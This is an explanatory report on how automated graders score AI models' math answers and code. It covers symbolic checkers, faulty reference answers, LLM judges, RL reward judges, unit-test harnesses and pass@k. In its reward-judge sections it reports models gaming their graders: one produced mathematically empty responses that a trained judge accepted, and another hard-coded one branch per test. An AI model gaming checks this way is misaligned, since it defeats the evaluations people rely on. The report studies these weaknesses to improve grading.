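Measuring a checker's error rate requires determining which answers are right. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, did this for 8,000 responses. They took 1,000 problems from each of four collections that developers use to train reasoning models, and had four models of different strength answer them. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer for each response, and it labelled whether the two answers were equivalent.

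To check GPT-4o's labels, two people independently marked 1,000 examples, 200 of which came from a fifth collection covering general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree.

Huang and colleagues tested three graders on the responses of one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The grader from VERL, a library for training models, mostly matches strings. The Qwen-Math grader and Math-Verify both parse LaTeX. The table gives their recall (the averages are simple means of the four columns):

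| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The paper reports that rule-based graders have an average recall of 86%, so they reject 14% of right answers. The string matcher rejects about that share, while the two graders that parse the answer reject about 7% or 8%. All three do worst on Skywork-OR1, where even Math-Verify rejects about one right answer in eight.

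Precision was about 99% or higher everywhere, so almost all the answers these graders accepted were correct. This is partly because precision rises with the share of answers the model gets right, and partly because this kind of grader tends to err by rejecting correct answers.

In one of the published failures, the problem is to count the points inside a polygon with n sides where its diagonals cross. The reference answer is C<sub>n</sub><sup>4</sup>, the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A simplifier could confirm that these are the same formula, but only if the parser reads this C as a number of combinations. In another failure, the reference answer for an angle is π/4 and the model wrote 45°.

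Recall was lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on responses from the study's two reasoning models, lower than for either of the two older models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems rather than to how the models write, because stronger models solve more of the hard problems, which have more complicated answers. If so, a grader's recall will fall as models improve, even if its code stays the same. The three graders also did worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35%, 58% and 47% of right answers on the general science collection.

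A symbolic checker can be much more accurate if its developers keep repairing it. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote a SymPy grader for MathArena and added two safeguards. If the grader couldn't read an answer, it prompted the model to restate it. This was essential for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost never boxed its answer, however detailed the instructions. A model judge also marked every answer, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement between the two graders, which occurred for fewer than 1% of answers. The true error rate could be slightly higher, because both graders might make the same mistake. As the questions moved towards research mathematics, the SymPy grader needed increasing manual repair, and in August 2026 the team replaced it with a model judge.

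Another approach is to have the model submit its answer as code, so the grader doesn't have to find it in a closing sentence or parse LaTeX. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes this procedure for FrontierMath, the research group's set of several hundred very hard problems. The model must submit a short Python function that returns its answer as a specified type of object, often a whole number or a SymPy expression. A model that solves the problem but never submits a function gets no credit.

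### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect equivalence test marks answers wrongly if the benchmark's stored answer is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports faulty items in fifteen benchmarks, including one from SVAMP, a set of primary-school problems. In that problem, Allan brings 5 balloons to the park, and Jake brings 6 and then buys 3 more there. The question is how many balloons Jake brought to the park. The stored answer is 9, so the checker rejects the correct answer, 6, and gives the point to a model that misreads the question the same way the answer's writer did.

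Sometimes a benchmark's solution is right but its final answer was copied wrongly. *ASyMOB* (2025) gives an example from OlympiadBench, a collection of contest problems. The full solution correctly ends with y = ½√x, but the final-answer field contains "½, √x". The stray comma turns one expression into a list of two, so a symbolic checker rejects every right answer. *ASyMOB* cites earlier work that puts labelling and formatting errors at up to 5–10% of existing mathematics benchmarks.

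More recent audits have gone through whole collections. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), in some cases only to repair the typesetting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary answer checking. Among the tagged problems:

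- 115 ask for a proof, so the reference answer may be no more than "Yes, proven".
- 61 came with an image in the original contest, and the dataset usually lacks it. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown". GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference answer is 23.
- 54 ask for an estimate and award points for closeness. One of GPT-5's estimates deserved 18.44 points out of 20, but it didn't equal the exact value, so it scored zero.

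That audit checked the questions but not the reference answers. The team found some wrong reference answers later, when it examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two model judges had disagreed. The dataset was at fault in 14 cases, and in 11 of those the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 81 + 4 = 85, 18 − 1 = 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given the complete solution, every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), but a grader that relies on the reference answer has to reject it. The 11% is not an estimate for Omni-MATH as a whole, because wrong reference answers are especially likely to turn up among disputed cases.

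FrontierMath has the highest published error rate, even though expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed its problems. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By the time Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which brought the figure to 42%.

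Not all of these were wrong reference answers, and part of the growth may come from a change in what counts as an error. According to systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 FrontierMath problems found two with incorrect answers and six with missing assumptions. The incorrect answers alone give an error rate of about 6%, close to the original 7%. Counting the problems with missing assumptions as errors too would raise the rate to 23%.

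On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If the old version marked correct answers wrong on all 19, someone who solved every problem would have scored 62%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on Tier 4 after the correction.

Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the remaining lost points. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and 5 of the stored answers are wrong. A model that solves 60% of the 95 sound problems fails on 38 of them, so the wrong references account for 5 of its 43 lost points. A model that solves 98% of the sound problems fails on about 2, so they account for 5 of about 7.

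Dekoninck and colleagues had 24 candidate problems late in building Apex, a set of contest problems that the best models of August 2025 couldn't solve. After checking the problems and their human solutions more thoroughly, they dropped 12 because flaws made them unsolvable.

For this reason, some researchers now examine a strong model's apparent failures one at a time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts attributed each failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. Most grader errors came from rule-based graders that failed to recognize answers written in an equivalent form or with a different convention, much as happens in mathematics.

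### Right answers without a solution

A model can also give the reference answer without having solved the problem. A blind guess on the AIME is right one time in a thousand, but a model rarely has to guess blindly, because it can work out a few small cases, notice a pattern, and extrapolate from it. *RefGrader* (2025), a study of automated proof grading, sorts the faults in a model's olympiad solutions into types that include arguing from an example, proposing an answer without verifying it, inventing facts, and assuming the conclusion. Each of these faults loses marks in a proof contest, but none does when only a number is required and the model gets it right.

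An extreme example among the faulty Omni-MATH problems asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement at the November 2023 HMMT contest. Ballon and colleagues point out that nobody could know this without the question papers. GPT-5 gave the right answer anyway, either by guessing or because it had seen the papers in training, and was marked correct.

Right answers with bad arguments seem to be uncommon in the standard contests, at least for strong models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects model-written solutions in which graders judged the whole argument. Graders accepted 95.7% of 93 solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, 97.8% of 103 from HMMT, and all 114 from a contest at Brown University. The lowest rate among these answer-based contests was 92.6%, for one at Stanford, so at most about 7% of the solutions from any of them can have combined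 a right answer with a bad argument. Acceptance rates were lower in proof contests. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the proof exam for which the AIME is a qualifier, graders accepted 35% of solutions in one part of the corpus and 67% in another.

This doesn't mean that a model with a high AIME score can write proofs. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. A year later, Dekoninck and colleagues graded the 2026 exam with a jury of three models and then reviewed every solution by hand. They list the results beside the same models' scores on final-answer contests:

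| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two columns use different problems, and the USAMO has only six, so small differences mean little. Final answers appear to overstate the ability of every model except the two GPT models, by different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on final answers but lower than both on proofs.

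In research mathematics, the gap between answering questions and proving theorems is still wide for the newest models. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of MathArena's September 2026 final-answer questions but proved only 35.8% of that month's theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% and 47.2%. Again the problems differ, and writing a proof that Lean accepts takes more than knowing why a theorem is true, so the gap doesn't measure the share of right answers that rest on bad reasoning.

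Models now label guesses as such more often. On the August questions, GPT-6 Astra got 13 final answers wrong and labeled all of them as guesses. A grader that compares only final answers doesn't use these labels, so it would give a lucky guess the same credit as a correct answer reached by derivation.

One remedy is to have another model read the reasoning. The metric CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if the final answer is right and a model judge also accepts the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether such judges detect mistakes. The researchers inserted errors into 720 solutions and gave them to three judges, which accepted between 90% and 98% of the unedited versions. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning while leaving the right final answer in place had no measurable effect on any judge's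 acceptance rate. Changing only the final number lowered acceptance by 75, 64 and 20 percentage points. Two of the judges were mostly rechecking the final answer. The third, which the metric specifies, still accepted 71% of solutions whose final answer had been made wrong.

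## Can a language model compare the answers instead?

A good language model can now compare final answers in mathematics with very few errors. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the model judge that replaced MathArena's SymPy grader in August 2026. On all earlier editions of ArXivMath, their monthly set of research questions, the judge agreed with the established labels on 99.65% of responses.

The error rate could be higher on messier answers. For those earlier editions, the team accepted only questions whose answers a rule-based program could check, which ruled out answers containing words. The team still asks for answers that such a program could check, although a judge now marks them.

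A judge can mark every answer, as it does for MathArena, or only the answers that a symbolic checker rejects. In either role, the judge may be a general-purpose model with written instructions or a small model trained only to compare answers, which takes less computing power to run.

### What the judge's instructions allow

MathArena's judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response. It returns one point or none, with a short explanation. Its instructions are to compare final answers without solving the problem again or grading the reasoning, and they settle many doubtful cases in advance:

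| Accept | Reject |
|---|---|
| An equivalent fraction, or a factored or expanded form | A missing answer |
| A different letter for a dummy variable, such as the n in a sum over all n | A rounded value, unless the question or reference answer permits it |
| The elements of an unordered set in another order | An answer that changes a sign, condition or domain |
| A right answer outside a box | A right answer that the model considered but did not choose |
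| A lucky guess, or a right answer with a faulty explanation | |

The judge must also treat the reference answer as correct. This stops it from substituting a mistaken solution of its own, but wrong reference answers then cause the same errors as they do with a symbolic checker. The judge must also ignore any instructions inside the response, because the wording of a response can influence a model that reads it as text, which is not a risk with SymPy.

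In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without mathematics software. Their judges decide whether a competent mathematician would accept an answer, and should lean towards yes if its difference from the reference answer looks like a matter of notation, convention or a harmless factor. An answer that differs by a conventional factor could therefore pass in their study and fail in MathArena.

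Their instructions are stricter than MathArena's about the form of an answer, because they require a specific form when the question asks for one. MathArena's instructions treat factored and expanded expressions as equivalent, so a judge that followed them literally would accept 36 − 4x² as an answer to the MATH problem that asks for that expression to be factored. This matters little for ArXivMath, which asks for new results, but it would matter in a benchmark of school algebra.

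### Answers that defeat SymPy

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 problems, PrincipiaBench, in which every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. They give three examples of matching answers that a SymPy-based grader rejected:

| Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|
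| (1/2π) · 1/(1 + v²) · e<sup>−u/2</sup>, u > 0, v ∈ ℝ | 1/(2π(v² + 1)) · e<sup>−u/2</sup> for u > 0, v ∈ ℝ |
| −4ni, with the i in upright type | −4in |
| "The generating function is" 2t²/(1 − t²) · ∏<sub>n≥1</sub> 1/(1 − t<sup>n</sup>) | 2t²/(1 − t²) · ∏<sub>m=1…∞</sub> 1/(1 − t<sup>m</sup>) |

The first two failures are more likely to come from parsing, perhaps of the conditions on u and v or of the upright i, than from the order of the terms. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute them partly to the order, but SymPy ignores the order of ordinary sums and products once it has parsed them.

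They chose OpenAI's o3 as the only judge for the benchmark. To test it, they collected 200 answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed. Math-Verify had accepted half of these and o3 the other half. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both labels agreed. o3 was right in 158 of them and Math-Verify in 10.

These figures show that Math-Verify can wrongly accept complicated answers as well as wrongly reject them. It had accepted 93 of the 168, and the annotators considered only 5 of those correct. But the figures don't estimate how often either grader is wrong on ordinary answers, because the two graders disagreed on every case in the sample and one of them had to be wrong each time. The sample also leaves out any answer that both graders misjudged, and the 32 that people couldn't settle.

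The researchers then gave the same 168 cases to other models:

| Judge | Trained for comparison? | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 95.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 94.6% |
| o3 | No | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 92.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Yes | 91.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | Yes | 88.7% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Yes | 81.5% |

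Comparing two answers is much easier than finding one. Qwen3-4B solves well under half of PrincipiaBench, yet it judges these disputed answers almost as well as o3, which solves 63%. The models trained to compare answers did worse than general-purpose ones, mostly because they rejected too many right answers.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

Snopov and Magai asked models to write their answers in SymPy's own notation, which avoids having to parse LaTeX. The symbolic checker still accepted only 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) served as judges and voted on the rest. They overturned 747 rejections, raising the share accepted to about 58%. If the judges were right, the checker had rejected nearly a third of the correct answers.

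The three judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases. Models with the same instructions can make the same mistake, so this agreement is reassuring but doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers therefore inspected 30% of these cases by hand. The judges' decisions accounted for between 23% and 44% of a model's accepted answers, and Snopov and Magai warn that this makes small gaps between models fragile.

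They nevertheless hope to do without judges. They think a symbolic checker that handled more equivalent forms could close most of the gap for numbers and formulas. But MathArena's team gave up such a checker when harder questions made it brittle.

Running the checker first saves work, since the judges saw about 2,400 answers instead of 3,990. It also gives every wrong answer two chances to pass. Take a checker with a recall of 90% and a true negative rate of 95%, and suppose that the judge accepts 80% of the right answers that reach it and 5% of the wrong ones:

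- Recall rises to 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 98%.
- The true negative rate falls to 0.95 × 95% = 90.25%.

The judge can't correct the checker's false acceptances because it never receives them. The arrangement therefore works better for answers that the checker rarely accepts wrongly, such as numbers and short formulas, than for the matrices and piecewise functions in PrincipiaBench.

### What can go wrong with a judge

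Two judges can mark the same response differently. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that asks models to prove false statements and scores how they react. They regraded the responses of 11 models with three other judges, which agreed with the original judge on 96.9% to 98.3% of responses. Ten models' scores changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Muse Spark Open's score rose from 27.0% to as much as 34.6% because some of its responses were ambiguous or incomplete. Comparing final answers leaves less to interpretation, so judges probably differ less on that task.

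The same experiment gives some evidence on whether judges favour their own answers, because all four were also among the models under test:

| Model | Score from itself | Scores from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 76.7% | 76.7–77.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8% | 51.5–53.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 26.1–27.4% |

Only Gemini 4 Argon gave itself a higher score than every other judge gave it, and the next-highest score was within half a point. Snopov and Magai's three judges were also among the models tested in their study. The majority vote offers some protection against judges favoring their own answers, because no model could pass its own answer unless another judge agreed.

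Judges can also be inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues removed 128 of 2,286 problems from PrincipiaBench after finding that the verdicts on them varied too much. When they used GPT-OSS-120B to sort eight answers into matching groups, it sometimes decided that answer A matched B and B matched C, but A did not match C. Real equality can't behave like this, and the researchers had to add a step to repair such contradictions. (A symbolic checker with a numerical tolerance can produce the same contradiction, for instance when A and C lie just too far apart and B lies between them.)

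A score is harder to reproduce if it depends on a model that a company hosts, because the company may change or withdraw the model. MathArena publishes its judge's instructions and the models' responses, so other researchers can at least regrade the responses. Using a judge with downloadable weights avoids more of the problem. One such judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as o3 on Aggarwal and colleagues' disputed cases.

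Cost matters little for a benchmark with a few thousand responses, but it matters a lot in training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained models for up to 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and 32 attempts at each problem, so a full run requires grading about eight million attempts.

### When the judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training problem several times, a grader rewards the right answers, and training makes responses like those more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

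A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward for the group and s is its standard deviation. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

False rejections harm training in two ways. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If the grader rejects both, all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the grader accepts only one, training discourages the other right attempt along with the wrong ones.

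In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a rule-based grader rejects correct answers. They had two larger models check 226,000 responses that the grader had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one error. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Early in a training run, the rule-based grader marked all eight attempts wrong for about 50% of the problems. By the larger models' verdicts, all eight were wrong for about 35%.

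Running such large models throughout training would be too expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a small one, TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models labelled its 159,000 training examples, half of which were right answers and half wrong. TinyV takes the question and both answers as input and outputs "True" or "False". It checks only the answers that the rule-based grader rejects, and adds about 6% to the cost of training.

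The researchers then trained two models with and without TinyV:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The clearest gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because rule-based graders mark their answers badly. A language model graded the answers on that benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, which a rule-based grader marked, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose ones on which the rule-based grader had rejected correct answers.

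Huang and colleagues found a benefit on a more ordinary training set, DeepScaleR. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rewards from either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. The hybrid raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and made training take 25.7% longer. Training for longer with Math-Verify alone did not match the hybrid's score.

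The researchers then trained the small judge to compare answers. On labelled answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. However, it was a worse source of rewards than the untrained version, and the model trained on its rewards peaked at an average benchmark score of 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply, but the marks from GPT-4o, which independently checked samples of the model's work, later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce responses that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted as correct, and training eventually collapsed.

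A test on labelled answers can easily miss a weakness like this, because the score hardly changes if the judge wrongly accepts a response that models almost never write. But reinforcement learning makes that response more common each time the judge rewards it, until the model writes it routinely.

Huang and colleagues then tested judges with 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers to 471 problems. The trained judge accepted one kind 35% of the time, up from 22% before its training. Larger models generally accepted fewer worthless answers, though not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12%.

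xVerify-3B, a trained judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted almost all of these answers. Its rewards also stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout a training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a worthless answer more opportunity to lead the judge astray. TinyV also answers directly, although Xu and colleagues chose that design for speed.

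Aggarwal and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters most when the answers are complicated. They trained a small Qwen3 model with three different graders on two sets of problems, starting from an average benchmark score of 13.3:

| Source of rewards | After DeepScaleR (mostly simple answers) | After Principia Collection (complicated answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
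| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Training with general-verifier as the judge of the complicated answers left the model worse than it began, even though that judge had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect judge can spoil training. The decline may be partly due to the model exploiting the judge, which Huang and colleagues had found easy to fool. A strong judge that writes out its reasoning can still work, since GPT-OSS-120B does this and gave by far the best result.

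### Does the weakness matter for a benchmark?

A judge's willingness to accept worthless answers matters much less in a benchmark than in training, because the model being tested gets no feedback from the judge and can't learn what it will accept. In Huang and colleagues' tests, their hybrid grader kept its precision above 98% on ordinary responses. The small untrained judge inside it accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several categories of worthless answers, but models seldom write such answers unless they have been rewarded for it.

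The risk returns if a developer has trained a model against the judge that later grades it, or against a similar one. Any exploit the model learned would then also raise its benchmark score. Aggarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT-OSS-120B for rewards and o3 for the benchmark. Outsiders can't always take the same precaution, because they may not know which judge a company used in training. Developers can also test many versions of a model on a public benchmark and release the one with the highest score. This gives much weaker feedback than training does, but it still favours versions whose wrong answers the judge happens to accept.

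The exploits that Huang and colleagues observed would at least be easy to find, because anyone who read a few dozen of the accepted responses would notice that they contained no mathematics.

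## How do unit tests grade generated code?

Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function, `common`, that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT gave Liu and colleagues a solution that works essentially like this:

```
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The software that grades it is a test harness, which first has to find the code in the model's response.

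### From response to program

Chat models usually surround their code with explanation, so Liu and colleagues kept only the text inside ChatGPT's code blocks. Codex, an older kind of model, continued the text of the function and then wrote other functions, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output at the first unindented line that began with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or `#`.

Rules like these can remove part of a correct answer. Chen and colleagues print a Codex program that counts the even and odd palindromes up to n. Its logic is sound, but it crashes and is marked wrong because it calls three helper functions, including `is_palindrome`, that it never defines. Codex may have been about to define them, but the first unindented `def` would have ended its response. Length limits can also cut answers short. ChatGPT tended to repeat the problem and explain it at length, and for about 11%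 of problems it could need more than the usual 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues doubled the limit for problems with very long descriptions.

Some responses contain no usable program. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) counts refusals, unfinished code and programs in the wrong language as failures, while *EvoCodeBench* (2026) reports responses without readable code as a separate category. These cases now seem uncommon. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a study of models on hard algorithmic problems, calls them negligible.

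### Two ways to run a test

The harness then runs the program in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which gives each program an imitation of the host computer's resources, and firewall rules that block network connections. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes starting a separate container for every program. EvalScope runs code directly on the user's computer by default, though it recommends a sandbox.

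HumanEval and MBPP use assertions, lines of Python that raise an error if a condition is false. One assertion for `common` looks like this:

```
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
```

Contest problems usually require a whole program that reads its input and prints an answer. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites that uses both formats. One problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. To test a solution, the harness could send it the lines `4` and `1234`, as if someone had typed them, and check that it prints 6.

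Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) also mixed the formats in *LiveCodeBench*. They collected contest problems as they appeared, so they could test models on problems published after the models were trained. Of the first 511 problems, 235 came from LeetCode, which supplies the opening of a function, and the rest came from AtCoder and Codeforces, where contestants write whole programs.

An assertion compares Python values, so spacing can't affect the result and 2 equals 2.0. But a tuple doesn't equal a list, so the assertion would reject `(2, 3)` in place of `[2, 3]`. When programs print their answers, the harness compares text, so format matters more, but it can grade programs in any language. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 232 contest problems for both Python and C++.

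### All tests, within the limits

A program that fails gets a label such as compile error, runtime error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer. The label doesn't change the score, but it matters to anyone studying why models fail. The grader for one set of problems in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* recorded crashes as wrong answers. When the researchers reran 300 programs labeled as wrong answers, 170 crashed.

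Benchmarks rarely give partial credit. On APPS's introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on average but passed every test on only 3.9% of the problems. The average is hard to interpret because a program that always prints "NO" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues found that every model they plotted scored lower as they ran more of the tests, so they required programs to pass every test.

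Time limits stop infinite loops, and in contests they also exclude slow algorithms. HumanEval originally allowed three seconds for a problem's whole test suite. Liu and colleagues gave each test four times as long as the reference solution took, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. The *Program Execution* documentation for their software, EvalPlus, now gives a default minimum of one second and a default memory limit of 4 GB.

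Time limits can change scores substantially on harder problems. Chen and colleagues let Codex make 1,000 attempts at each of APPS's interview-level problems, with a three-second limit. Codex solved 3.7% of the problems, or 7.9% counting programs that failed only because they ran out of time. These programs should fail under contest rules, but the higher figure might be more useful for judging whether Codex found a correct method.

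### Wrong programs that pass

ChatGPT's `common` function passes all of HumanEval's tests but is wrong. It sorts the elements shared by two lists, then puts them into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a small whole number normally goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, matching the tests' expected output. But 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6, so if both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

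Wrong programs are more likely to pass when the outputs are easy to guess. Some APPS problems have only two tests, and GPT-Neo passed both tests on 12 of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 programs by hand and found that 8 were wrong. They reported a false positive rate below 1% because they divided the 8 by all 886 two-test problems that the model had failed to solve. The true negative rate was 99%, but the precision was only 33%.

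A model that sees the tests can also write code that handles only the tested cases. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes a model that was learning from its own successful programs. Given all three tests for each MBPP problem, it began to write one `if` statement per test. The researchers then showed it only the first test and graded its code on all three.

The examples in a contest problem's description are a weak test suite too. *MExAS* (2026) uses 6,109 contest submissions, of which 221 passed every example but were rejected by the online judge. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) grades with at most three public tests per problem, so some of the programs it accepts are probably wrong.

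Even official contest tests miss errors. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) examines a program that got full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. The program contains a loop whose number of steps is the square of the number of cows that share a strategy. In the official tests, too few cows share a strategy for the program to run out of time. With 200,000 cows using the same strategy, the loop needs 40 billion steps and the program exceeds the time limit.

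### Where the expected outputs come from

People can write expected outputs by hand, as they did for HumanEval and MBPP, or take them from a contest's organisers. Neither method easily produces hundreds of tests for every problem. To add tests to HumanEval, Liu and colleagues generated new inputs and ran the reference solution on each to get the expected output.

This makes the reference solution the authority on what is right, and HumanEval's reference solutions were not reliable enough for that. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Problem 124, for example, asks whether a date is valid, and its reference solution contains this check for the shorter months:

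```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the function rejects day 31 in every month. HumanEval's own tests didn't expose the mistake. If Liu and colleagues had used this solution to generate the expected output for 12-31-1999, the harness would have rejected correct programs and accepted any with the same bug. They rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

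Another safeguard is to check tests against several independent solutions. Wang and colleagues ran their collected tests on contestants' accepted programs and dropped problems where those programs failed.

### Estimating pass@k

A model can write a different program each time it attempts a problem, so the score from one run is partly luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Averaging the results of several attempts reduces this noise. Researchers can also use those attempts to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests.

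Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

The difficulty is that p is unknown. One could make k attempts and record whether any passed, but this gives a very noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the number that pass, c. They then calculate the chance that k programs picked at random from the n would include at least one that passes. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

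1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all problems. If 3 out of 10 programs pass:

- For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 30%, which is simply the share that passed.
- For k = 5, it is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 91.7%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any particular group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> of containing only failures. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of all such groups that contain only failures, so its average is also (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

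Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed pass rate into the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average for k above 1. Here the pass rate is 3/10, so for k = 5 the formula gives 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83.2%. This calculation amounts to putting each program back before picking the next, so the same failure can count more than once. They also show that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. A model could therefore appear to improve just because researchers had made more attempts.

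Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem. Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100. Jain and colleagues used 10 attempts per problem but reported only pass@1, which is closer to what a user gets from asking once.

### Weak tests and repeated attempts
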